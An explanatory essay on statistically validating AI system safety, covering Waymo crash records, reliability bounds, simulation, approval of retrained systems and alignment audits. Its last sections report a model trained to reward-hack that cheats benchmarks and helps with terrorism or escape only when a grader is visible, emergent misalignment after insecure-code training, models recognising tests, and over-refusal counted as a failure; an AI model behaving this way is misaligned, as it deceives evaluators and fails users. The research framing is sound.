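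Waymo's record in Atlanta is long enough to show a reduction in airbag crashes, but too short to show one in crashes that cause serious injury or death. Over 5.4 million miles there, Waymo had 94% fewer crashes that set off an airbag than human drivers would have had, a statistically significant difference. It had no crashes that caused serious injury or death, but human drivers would have had only about 1.2, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 30% chance of having none.

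The mileage is also weak evidence of safety in conditions the cars seldom or never meet. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has too few miles on them, and none of its cities gets much snow. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver, a comparison that Waymo makes in separate research. The figures also combine results from all of Waymo's software versions, and they may not hold for a retrained version.

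Waymo gathered this evidence while passengers and other road users were already exposed to the cars, so it can't have justified the decision to start. The company relies on tests before release for that decision. It cites a RAND study that found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Even on that argument, somebody has to show before release that the cars are at least slightly safer than human drivers.

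### What a clean record predicts

Aviation engineers met this problem long before carmakers did. The usual requirement for critical systems on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that this still leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

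In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test software that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software fails on average once in 10 billion hours. With 10 copies running continuously, testers would wait about 114,000 years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. A single failure would give them only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

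Driving is much more dangerous than that. At 25 mph, human driving works out at about one death every 3.7 million hours, which falls within the range that Butler and Finelli call moderate reliability. A large taxi fleet can therefore collect useful evidence about deaths within a few years, while no realistic amount of testing could do the same for flight control software.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean record says about the future. They considered a tester with no prior knowledge, who in effect treats every failure rate as equally plausible. If the system has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time t is

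t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 hours without one is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. For a 50% chance of a billion hours without a failure, the tester would first have to observe a billion such hours.

This fits the earlier formula. A thousand hours without a failure support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below 3 per 1,000 hours. That is a weak claim, because a system that failed at that rate would have only a 5% chance of running another thousand hours without a failure.

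A tester who has good reason to expect a reliable system can claim more, but the claim then depends mainly on that reason. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the tester wants to claim a 50% chance that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. The test adds so little evidence that the tester must have believed almost the same claim before it began.

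A good record with earlier products gives only modest support for a claim that a new one is safe. If a company's methods have met the requirement on all of n earlier products, then by the same kind of reasoning the chance that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten successes. This assumes that the new product is much like the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

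Finding and fixing faults gets slower too. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a command and control system whose developers repaired each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures turn up first, leaving the rarer ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. One copy of the program would probably never show such a fault, but a million copies would together run for 5,000 years in less than two days.

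These limits apply to very demanding requirements. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Ashmore also argues that engineers may miss chances to reduce risk if they don't try to quantify reliability where they can.

### When the conditions change

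All these calculations assume that the system meets the same mix of conditions in use as in the test. The overall failure rate is an average over conditions:

failure rate = sum over conditions of (share of use × failure rate in that condition)

Suppose a car crashes once in 10 million miles on dry roads and once in 100,000 miles on snow. If 0.1% of its test miles are on snow, it crashes about 1.1 times per 10 million miles. If its owner moves to a place where 10% of the miles are on snow, the same car crashes about 11 times per 10 million miles. The test was done correctly, but it underestimates the crash rate there by a factor of ten.

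In *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (2025), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich describes the same problem for machine learning in general. Learning theory gives statistical guarantees only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. If a system is used mostly in conditions that the training data covered poorly, its errors can be arbitrarily large.

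The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of US experts, gives examples of machine learning systems that do worse when conditions differ from those in training. A drone trained by reinforcement learning beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second, but when the organisers changed the track slightly, human champions beat the drone easily. Models that diagnose pneumonia or retinal disease perform poorly on data from other hospitals or devices, and models trained on images from particular MRI scanners lose accuracy on images from others.

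Engineers in other fields shorten testing by using harsher conditions than they expect in normal use. A bridge that holds twice its normal load will almost certainly hold the normal one. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this kind of inference rarely works for software, because software failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of one identifiable stress. A program that passes a hard test may still fail an easier one.

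Dietterich proposes a partial check on what a trained system does between the cases it has seen. For two neighbouring training examples x₁ and x₂, engineers look for the largest value of

| f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − [αf(x₁) + (1 − α)f(x₂)] |

as α goes from 0 to 1. Here f is the trained system's output, and the part in square brackets is a straight line between its outputs for the two examples. A small value means that the system does nothing erratic between them. Dietterich warns that the methods for calculating this may not work on large systems, and the check says nothing about conditions unlike any in the training data.

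A mathematical proof could in principle cover every input of a given kind without any testing. But according to the National Academies, researchers have tried proof methods mainly on small collections of images, and the methods lag current vision systems by orders of magnitude. Its committee considers it infeasible to scale them to give meaningful guarantees for large language models. Even a valid proof applies only to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

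Machine learning also falls far short of the accuracy expected in safety engineering. The National Academies compare the best accuracy on a standard image-recognition test, 97.0%, with a common expectation for safety-critical systems, 99.9999999%. By the rule above, confirming the second figure would take about 3 billion images in a row without an error. The committee does not expect machine learning alone to reach that accuracy and wants engineers to add other safeguards around it. It also warns that some assumptions behind these systems can't be checked before use, in particular that the training data vary in all the ways that matter.

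### Driving in a simulator

A simulator lets testers run far more miles than a fleet could drive, without crashes hurting anyone. They describe a scene, including the road, the weather, and everyone's position and speed. The simulator works out what the car's sensors would register, and the driving software responds by steering or braking. The simulator then advances the scene by a fraction of a second and repeats the process until the scene ends or the car hits something. At 25 simulated miles an hour, 10,000 computers running in parallel could cover 275 million miles in about 46 days.

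Butler and Finelli examined testing faster than real time, which works best for software that acts rarely. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each in a tenth of a second, even their one-in-a-billion requirement takes about 16 months of testing, compared with more than a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second. Flight control software is like the second system, with no idle time to skip. Someone must also decide whether each output is right, which often takes longer than producing it. This is easier for driving, because a simulator can detect a collision automatically.

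Simulation can also provide evidence about fatal crashes without waiting for the software to be involved in any. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but Waymo ran the study itself. And because all the crashes began with human mistakes, the study could not reveal a kind of crash that only the software would cause.

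A simulated mile is only as informative as the simulator is accurate. If simulated drivers brake for a car that cuts in more reliably than real drivers do, the simulated crash rate will be too low, and running another billion miles will make the estimate more precise but no more accurate. Testers can compare simulated scenes with recordings from real roads, but they have few recordings of the dangerous moments that matter most. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) describes such events as rare and expensive to collect, which is why researchers generate them artificially.

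### Searching for crashes

Most simulated driving is as uneventful as real driving, so testers may prefer to search for crashes deliberately. They choose some quantities to vary, such as a pedestrian's speed and when she steps into the road. They also choose a measure of danger, such as the smallest distance between her and the car. A search program runs the scene, records that distance, and adjusts the quantities to bring the car and the pedestrian closer together. It repeats this until it finds a crash or runs out of time.

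*Efficient falsification approach for autonomous vehicle validation using a parameter optimisation technique* (2020) uses reinforcement learning for this kind of search. A similar search produced the adversary that exposed a weakness in KataGo's Go play that years of ordinary play had missed.

A search can take only hours to find a crash that a fleet might not encounter in years, but it doesn't show how often that crash would happen. It may also find a crash that depends on a pedestrian running at 40 mph, which is no use to engineers because nobody runs that fast. Engineers can exclude such speeds from the search, but every restriction risks also excluding situations that could really happen.

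More seriously, the program searches only among the possibilities that someone gave it. Uber's software did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and that contributed to the death in Tempe. If its engineers had also left such people out of their test scenes, no search through those scenes would have exposed the flaw. So when a search finds no failures, the system may be safe, or the testers may have varied the wrong things.

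Near misses also provide evidence quickly, because they happen much more often than crashes. Dietterich suggests that companies count them, along with other anomalies, to discover new kinds of failure before anyone gets hurt. Some are easy to detect, such as when a car brakes extremely hard. But if a pedestrian jumps out of the way and the car passes at a safe distance, its sensors register nothing wrong. To count that as a near miss, a program must work out what would have happened if the pedestrian hadn't moved, and Dietterich says AI still needs methods for doing this.

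### Testing the dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling combines the speed of a deliberate search with an estimate of the real failure rate. Testers make dangerous situations much more common in the test than they are in reality, then give each result a weight that corrects for this:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × sum over N tests of [p(x)/q(x)] × fail(x)

Here x is the situation in one test, p(x) is how often it occurs in real use, q(x) is how often it occurs in the test, and fail(x) is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't.

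Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one real drive in 10,000. The self-driving car crashes in 1% of these cases and never otherwise, so its true rate is one crash per million drives. The testers don't know this. They run 10,000 simulated drives and include a dangerous cut-in in half of them:

| | Ordinary drive | Dangerous cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real drives, p | 99.99% | 0.01% |
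| Share of test drives, q | 50% | 50% |
| Weight, p/q | 1.9998 | 0.0002 |
| Test drives | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Crashes | 0 | 50 |

The estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or one crash per million drives, which is correct. With ordinary sampling, the testers would have needed about 50 million drives to see 50 crashes, 5,000 times as many as they needed with this method.

The estimate depends directly on p. If dangerous cut-ins actually occur on one drive in 1,000, the true crash rate is ten times higher than the estimate, and the test would not reveal it. Testers have to get p from records of real traffic, where dangerous events are rare and therefore hard to count.

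A poor choice of q can also make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose the same car also crashes on one in ten drives in thick fog. Fog occurs on one real drive in 1,000, but in only one test in 100,000, because the testers didn't think it was dangerous. They have a 99% chance of seeing no crash in fog, in which case the true crash rate is about 100 times their estimate. If they did see one, it would carry a weight of 100 and raise the estimate from one crash in a million drives to about one in 100.

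Real traffic makes this harder because a drive contains thousands of decisions by other drivers. The weight of a drive is the product of the weights of all the decisions the testers altered. These products vary so much that a few drives can dominate the average. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) is one of several attempts to make importance sampling work with many uncertain quantities at once.

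The best-known attempt is by Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2023. They trained the simulated cars around the self-driving car to behave dangerously at a few critical moments and drive normally the rest of the time, which keeps most of the weights at 1. They also removed the uneventful moments from the training data, since the simulated cars learn nothing about causing a crash from them. The researchers claimed that the method sped up testing by a factor of between a thousand and a hundred thousand. That would reduce 275 million miles of testing to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles.

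Other researchers have taken up the approach. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies it to tests that adapt to the vehicle, and *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework* treats it as evidence that learned methods can actively expose failures. Showing that a method can expose failures does not show that it can estimate a death rate reliably. Confirming a death rate on public roads would require driving the miles that the method is supposed to save. Testers can check its predictions for minor crashes, which fleets record in useful numbers, but they must then assume that it predicts fatal ones equally well.

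### Forecasting rare answers from a language model

Developers of language models typically test for a given danger with hundreds or thousands of queries, while a released model handles billions of queries a day. If a model gives no harmful answers in 900 test queries, the formula supports only the claim that it answers harmfully less than once in 300 queries. That would still allow up to 300 harmful answers in 90,000 queries.

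Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that it refuses today may have a small chance of producing a harmful answer tomorrow. Jones and colleagues measure that chance, p, instead of recording only whether one answer was harmful. Their forecast has four steps:

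1. Measure p for every test query.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.
4. To forecast the most dangerous of n queries, set the share to 1/n, solve for ψ, and convert it back into a probability.

The line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. If p is written as 10^−k, the line means that k shrinks by the same fraction each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer (k = 6), and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000 (k = 4). Then k shrinks by a third each time, so the worst of 10,000 queries should have a chance of about one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60.

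Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each substance, a model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers made forecasts from as few as 100 of them and compared these with what happened on 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these experiments, they used a quick stand-in for a harmful answer, such as the probability that the model would produce a particular sentence or keyword.

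When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 72% across all the sizes tested. Underestimating the risk is the dangerous error, and the method did this 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it may be enough to decide whether a problem needs attention before release. Small risks also add up. If a million people each send one query with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one person gets a harmful answer. A test of 900 of those queries would almost certainly find no harmful answers.

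The forecasts are least certain for very large numbers of queries, where developers need them most. A billion queries is about 11,000 times the largest number tested, and nobody knows whether the line stays straight that far out. Because the line depends on only ten scores, an unusual batch of test queries can tilt it. The forecasts also can't account for a separate group of queries, such as those containing a secret phrase that triggers harmful answers, if none of them appeared in the sample. The quick version of the method needs the model's internal probabilities, which outside testers may not have. Without them, testers have to sample many answers to each query.

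Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt. A self-driving taxi company can at least specify the streets and weather in which its cars will operate. Dietterich points out that general-purpose AI has no defined range of operating conditions outside narrow applications, so nobody can say with confidence which queries would be a representative sample. The first assumption also fails if a model recognises tests and answers them differently. Even if the sample is representative on the day of release, it stops being so once a new trick for getting round the model's refusals spreads online and people start sending queries unlike those the developer used to make its forecast.

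## Approving systems that are retrained again and again

A forecast also goes out of date when the developer changes the system. If a company spends a year testing one version and then retrains it, the evidence it has gathered is about a version it no longer uses. Most of that evidence is probably still relevant, since retraining often changes a system only a little, but the company has to decide how many of the old tests to run again. Assessors may be able to keep up if only a few tests need repeating, but if nearly all of them do, frequent retraining makes the backlog of unassessed versions permanent.

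### Starting from zero, or taking improvement for granted

The strictest rule is that a system's safety record doesn't carry over when it is retrained. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, a good record in use counts as evidence only if it comes from an identical system in identical conditions. A fleet that needs 69 weeks to drive the 275 million miles required for a claim about deaths could never support that claim under this rule if its developer released new software every month. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, find the rule too harsh. They concede that a small change can ruin a system's reliability, but say this is rare, so the old record should count as some evidence.

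Other rules rely on comparison with the old system. French railway law requires a change to leave the system at least as safe as before. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a simplified process, 510(k), for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, noticed that nobody seemed to have worked out what such claims imply mathematically. An assessor rarely knows that a new version is at least as good as the old one, and at best has good reason to think so.

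### Giving the old record partial credit

Littlewood and colleagues ask the assessor for two beliefs about the probability that a system fails when somebody calls on it, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system:

1. With confidence 1 − α, the old system's failure probability is at most p.
2. With confidence c, the new system's failure probability is no higher than the old one's.

An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs much more than this. It starts from a complete probability distribution over every combination of failure rates the two systems might have, which hardly anyone could justify. Littlewood and colleagues instead consider all the distributions that fit the two beliefs and pick the one that makes the new system look worst after n tests without a failure. Written as a weighted average, the failure probability that the assessor should then expect is at most

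S = [w × z × (1 − z)^n + (1 − w) × p × (1 − p)^n] / [w × (1 − z)^n + (1 − w) × (1 − p)^n]

Here w = 1 − c + α is the assessor's total doubt, and z is the new system's worst-case failure probability if the doubt is justified. This value is high enough to do harm but low enough to give the system a fair chance of passing all n tests. It satisfies z = 1 − n(1 − S)/(n + 1), so a computer solves the two equations together. The formula holds only if c is greater than α. Otherwise the bound is 1, and the assessor learns nothing from it.

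In one of their examples, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The last column of the table shows, for comparison, what a tester would expect with no old record, treating every failure rate as equally likely:

| Tests of the new system without a failure | Bound using the old record | Expected failure probability without it |
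|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.100% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.010% |

The old system's record helps most at the start. After ten tests, the bound is as low as it would be after about 190 tests without that record. By 1,000 tests the advantage is gone, and further tests hardly lower the bound. It can never fall below p, because a system that is "no worse than the old system" could be exactly as bad. The comparison is rough, since the last column does not show a worst case.

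The bound can fall further if the assessor has grounds to believe that the old system may contain no faults. If the assessor is 50% confident of this, 10,000 tests lower the bound to 0.0037%. Such a belief may be reasonable for a simple reactor shutdown program, but it makes no sense for an image-recognition system known to make mistakes.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn against a shortcut. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one might take the distribution of failure rates established for the old version and update it with the new version's test results. This is too optimistic. In one of their examples, 100,000 tests without a failure bring the cautious estimate down to 26 failures per million demands, while the shortcut gives about 9. The new version may be no better than the old one, so the tests should lower the assessor's estimate more slowly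 than the shortcut does.

The method's weakest point is c. Littlewood and colleagues chose their numbers arbitrarily and knew of no case where anyone had quantified confidence in an improvement. They suggest looking at how often similar repairs have made things worse. Developers of trained systems could do the same by counting how many past retrainings lowered performance on later tests.

The calculation also treats test results as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show that this assumption can make an assessment extremely optimistic. If failures come in clusters, a system may run for a long time without one and still have a high failure rate. In the extreme case, where each result always repeats the one before, a thousand successes provide no more evidence than one.

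### When a longer record doesn't help

In their 2021 paper, Salako and colleagues count successful runs of both systems. Their formulas apply to a new version on the same roads and to the same car in a new city. In one example, a company is 90% confident that its cars cause at most one death in 10 billion miles, a hundred times better than human drivers. Because of that confidence, it needs only 75.5 million miles without a death in the new city to claim, with 95% confidence, that the cars there are at least as safe as human drivers.

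Now suppose that the company also wants credit for its record in the old city, and is 95% confident that the new city is no more dangerous. The formulas give these requirements:

| Miles without a death in the old city | Miles without a death needed in the new city |
|---|---|
| 0 | 81 million |
| 100 million | 44 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

The last row looks absurd, since a better record in the old city should not make the company do more testing in the new one. It happens because the company's stated beliefs allow for cars that are superb in one city but just miss the target in the other. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to that possibility, and advise an assessor who gets such a result to look for evidence not reflected in the stated beliefs.

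If the company is only 80% confident that the new city is no more dangerous, the requirement starts at 87 million miles and rises, so the company would do better to leave the old city out of its argument. With 99% confidence, 100 million miles in the old city would be enough without any further driving. The value of old evidence therefore depends heavily on a judgement about the change. That judgement is harder to make about retraining than about a repair to one line of code, because retraining can alter millions of parameters at once.

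### Two ways for mistakes to build up

These methods assess a single replacement. A developer who retrains every month faces the same decision again and again, and small risks add up.

Suppose an assessor tests each update in a way that wrongly approves a bad one 5% of the time. That is a common standard for a single test. But if the developer submits 20 bad updates, each of which looks harmless, the chance that at least one gets through is

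1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

The assessor can bring this below 5% by allowing an error rate of only 0.25% on each test. Each test then needs roughly twice as many cases to recognise real improvements as reliably as before. The number 20 is also arbitrary, and if updates never stop, the error rate allowed for each one has to keep shrinking until hardly any update can pass.

Quality can also fall even when every test gives the right answer. Suppose the rule allows an update to be up to one percentage point less accurate than the version it replaces, because tests can't reliably detect smaller differences. Ten updates that each lose 0.9 points would all satisfy the rule, but together they would lower a system's accuracy from 90% to 81%. Drug researchers call this bio-creep, and it can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved.

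Bio-creep is a greater danger with software than with drugs because software is much faster and easier to update. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, point out that a manufacturer with good intentions may cause bio-creep, for example by making a test cheaper or simpler. Some manufacturers also change products for commercial reasons, such as to make comparison harder for competitors.

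### Rules for approving updates automatically

Feng and colleagues looked for an approval policy that avoids both problems and still lets good updates through. They simulated a program that decides whether a patient has a disease, and measured its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). Most of the policies required an update to be better on one measure and no more than five percentage points worse on the other. The policies differed in which earlier versions an update was compared with.

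The strictest of these policies compares each update with every version approved so far, starting with the oldest, and rejects it at the first comparison it fails. This prevents bio-creep, because a version that has drifted too far below any of its predecessors can't pass. The policy also limits the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 consecutive rounds to 0.2. Each new set of tests uses part of this error budget, which becomes available again once those tests are more than 15 rounds old. A variant restores part of the budget early when a new version clearly beats the previous best.

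The researchers ran each simulation 50 times. The table gives the program's sensitivity in three of them:

| Policy | Updates slowly get worse (at the end) | Updates get better, then rise and fall (at the end) | Updates learn from more data (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
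| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with all approved versions, with an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

In the first simulation, each update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, with the losses alternating between the two. Each update looked like an acceptable trade-off, but every pair made the program worse on both measures. A policy that compared each update only with the latest version approved about nine of them, and the program lost seven points of sensitivity. In the second simulation, comparing updates with the first version worked badly, because a program that had improved a lot could lose most of the gain and still beat the original.

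The strict policy did well in both cases, but it was slower to approve good updates. When updates improved with more data, approving everything gave the best average, almost ten points above the strict policy's, and never updating was by far the worst choice. A regulator who freezes every system avoids bad updates but leaves patients with a worse program.

All these results assume that the patients stay much the same. Feng and colleagues also simulated changing conditions, in which the better version kept switching. The strict policy then did worse than never updating, with an average sensitivity of 68.7% against 71.2%, because bad updates looked good when tested. A follow-up study, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), addresses this problem, which matters in practice because developers often retrain a system in response to changed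 conditions.

The policies also depend on learning the right answers soon after the program gives its own. Feng and colleagues mention a blood test for cancer from the company GRAIL. In its trial, the right answer is a doctor's diagnosis within 30 months. An assessor who waits for those diagnoses can't finish assessing a new version for two and a half years, however quickly the company retrains it. The test may even make the right answer impossible to learn, because patients and doctors act on its results.

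Neither policy can control errors indefinitely without rejecting many good updates. Feng and colleagues therefore suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

### How a test set wears out

The simulated policies test each version on newly collected patient data. Many developers can't afford to collect new data each time, so they test every version on the same held-out set. They never train on that set directly, but each score reveals a little about it, and they use the scores to decide what to try next.

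Suppose a developer who knows nothing about a subject submits 100 randomly filled answer sheets for a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Most score between 47% and 53% by luck. The developer then reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, so that all 100 are now slightly better than chance on this test. A final sheet that gives the majority answer to each question will score about 60%, or about 79% if the developer starts with 1,000 random sheets. The same method would still get about half of any new questions wrong.

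Developers don't guess at random, but choosing the best of many versions by their scores on one test set has a similar but smaller effect, and the test set gradually becomes training data.

Two methods published in 2015 slow this down by revealing less about the held-out data. In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) put a program between the developer and the held-out set. When the developer asks how well a version does, the program compares the version's scores on the training data and the held-out data. If the two are close, it reports only the training score, which the developer could have calculated anyway. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the held-out score with a small random error added, and counts that answer towards a fixed limit. The program also varies the threshold at random, so the developer can't work out the exact held-out score by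 asking many similar questions. Once the limit is reached, the developer needs a new held-out set.

Blum and Hardt (2015) designed their Ladder algorithm for competitions in which entrants submit many versions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The algorithm stores each entrant's best score. It reports a new score, rounded, only if the new version beats the old best by more than a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of five points, nearly all the random answer sheets would get the same reported score, and the developer could not tell which ones to reverse.

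Both methods make a test set last longer, but the Ladder hides real improvements smaller than its margin, and most updates to a mature system are small. Feng and colleagues add that such methods can't assess an update that uses a new kind of measurement, because the old test cases don't include it. These methods also can't fix a test set that was unrepresentative from the start, like the one in which every sedan was red.

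### Plans that fix changes in advance

The FDA used to approve only "locked" medical algorithms, which stay the same after approval, and required a separate review of later changes. In 2019, it proposed that manufacturers describe in advance the changes they expect to make and the procedure for checking them. After approving both, the agency would let the manufacturer make those changes without asking again. Feng and colleagues noted that the proposal did not specify what the procedure should be, and they tried to specify one.

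Congress gave the idea a legal basis in 2022 under the name predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's guidance, such a plan has three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer of a program that detects strokes might plan to retrain it on scans from more hospitals and commit to a minimum sensitivity and specificity on new scans. If a retrained version falls short, the plan doesn't cover its release. A change outside the plan, such as using the program for a different disease, generally needs a new review.

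The law also prevents one form of bio-creep. When another manufacturer claims that its new device is equivalent to one with such a plan, it must compare its device with the version the FDA reviewed, not with a later version that the plan allowed. Within a single plan, protection depends on the protocol. A protocol that compares each update only with the previous one can allow bio-creep, as Feng and colleagues found in their simulations.

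The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classifies as high-risk, which include many medical devices. A substantial modification to such a system requires a new conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that keep learning in use, the Act exempts changes that the provider fixed at the time of the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. The provider must also document how the system will continue to meet the requirements as it changes.

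Under these rules, part of the assessment happens before the change exists, when nobody is in a hurry. That can work well if the developer knows what kind of change is coming and which measurements would reveal harm. It is much harder for a general-purpose model, because the developer often can't predict what the next round of training will teach it. Approving a plan in advance also doesn't show that a particular update works.

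### Waymo's school-bus update

Even an update aimed at one known fault can be hard to assess. In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo car in Georgia passed a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Waymo's fleet had driven more than 100 million miles by then and was adding about two million a week, so NHTSA considered it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

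Waymo found a fault in its software. Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, according to the company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covered software released from 20 August 2025 until just before the 5 November release. Those dates suggest, but don't prove, that an earlier update introduced the fault. If so, older versions without the fault had driven most of the 100 million miles, so those miles provided no evidence about it.

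Waymo updated the cars' software on 17 November and said they now handled school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that month after the update. When Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December, all of them already had the new software. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district had counted 24 violations in all by mid-January.

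A car could also pass a school bus because a person gave it a wrong answer, as one of the January incidents shows. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a question to a human assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The software may have worked as designed. A test of the updated software alone would have missed this failure, because the system also includes the people who answer its questions.

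Five human drivers passed the same bus, so Waymo's claim to do better than people may be true. But doing better than people is a low standard when the law requires every driver to stop.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the update had worked. The agency said most of the incidents happened after Waymo completed the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

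Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the update, and the reason has not yet been established. The update may still have helped. The period after it is much longer than the one before, and by early 2026 the fleet was driving about twice as many miles a week, so more incidents would be likely even if the cars had become safer. Eight months without a citation is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, and a citation is issued only if somebody records the violation and acts on it. To measure the update's effect, investigators need to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered before and after it. By the rule for clean test runs, supporting a claim that the cars now pass fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses would take about 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation.

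## Examining a trained model for what tests did not show

If Waymo's cars stopped correctly for 3,000 school buses in a row, investigators would know that the cars rarely fail to stop, but not which features of a bus they had learned to respond to. One version might respond to the flashing lights, another to the stop arm and a third to the colour yellow. All three would have the same record until they encountered a bus with a broken stop arm, when the second might fail to stop.

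People can sometimes settle such questions by examining the trained system itself. They can look at its internal activity, compare it with the previous version, go through its training data, or question it far more persistently than in an ordinary test. For language models, researchers call this kind of search for hidden or unintended behaviour an alignment audit.

### Good scores from a model trained to cheat

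*Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Richard Qi and others at Anthropic trained a version of Claude in August 2026 on the worst training tasks they could find. Programs grade such tasks, and a badly made or impossible task can reward cheating. The resulting model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated on benchmarks in dozens of ways.

On tests that involved no hacking, benchmarks or grading, Hacker Opus did no worse than the ordinary Opus model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the open internet. But Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

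This model would have passed any number of ordinary tests, because it misbehaved only when there appeared to be a grade to earn. Anthropic chose the tasks because they were flawed, so the result doesn't show how often normal training has the same effect.

Training a model on one subject can also change its behavior on others. In 2025, Owain Evans and others trained a model to write insecure code, and it began giving harmful advice on unrelated matters, such as telling a bored user to try expired medicines. Some of the same researchers later taught a model the 19th-century names of birds, and it started to express 19th-century opinions about women, which a test on bird names would not have revealed.

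### Anthropic's criticism of safety tests

On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published a paper on gaps in current safety evaluations. The company wrote that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model turns down. A model that refuses every question about suicide scores well on this measure, but it fails a person in crisis who needs sympathy and directions to human help. Anthropic therefore wants developers to count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers.

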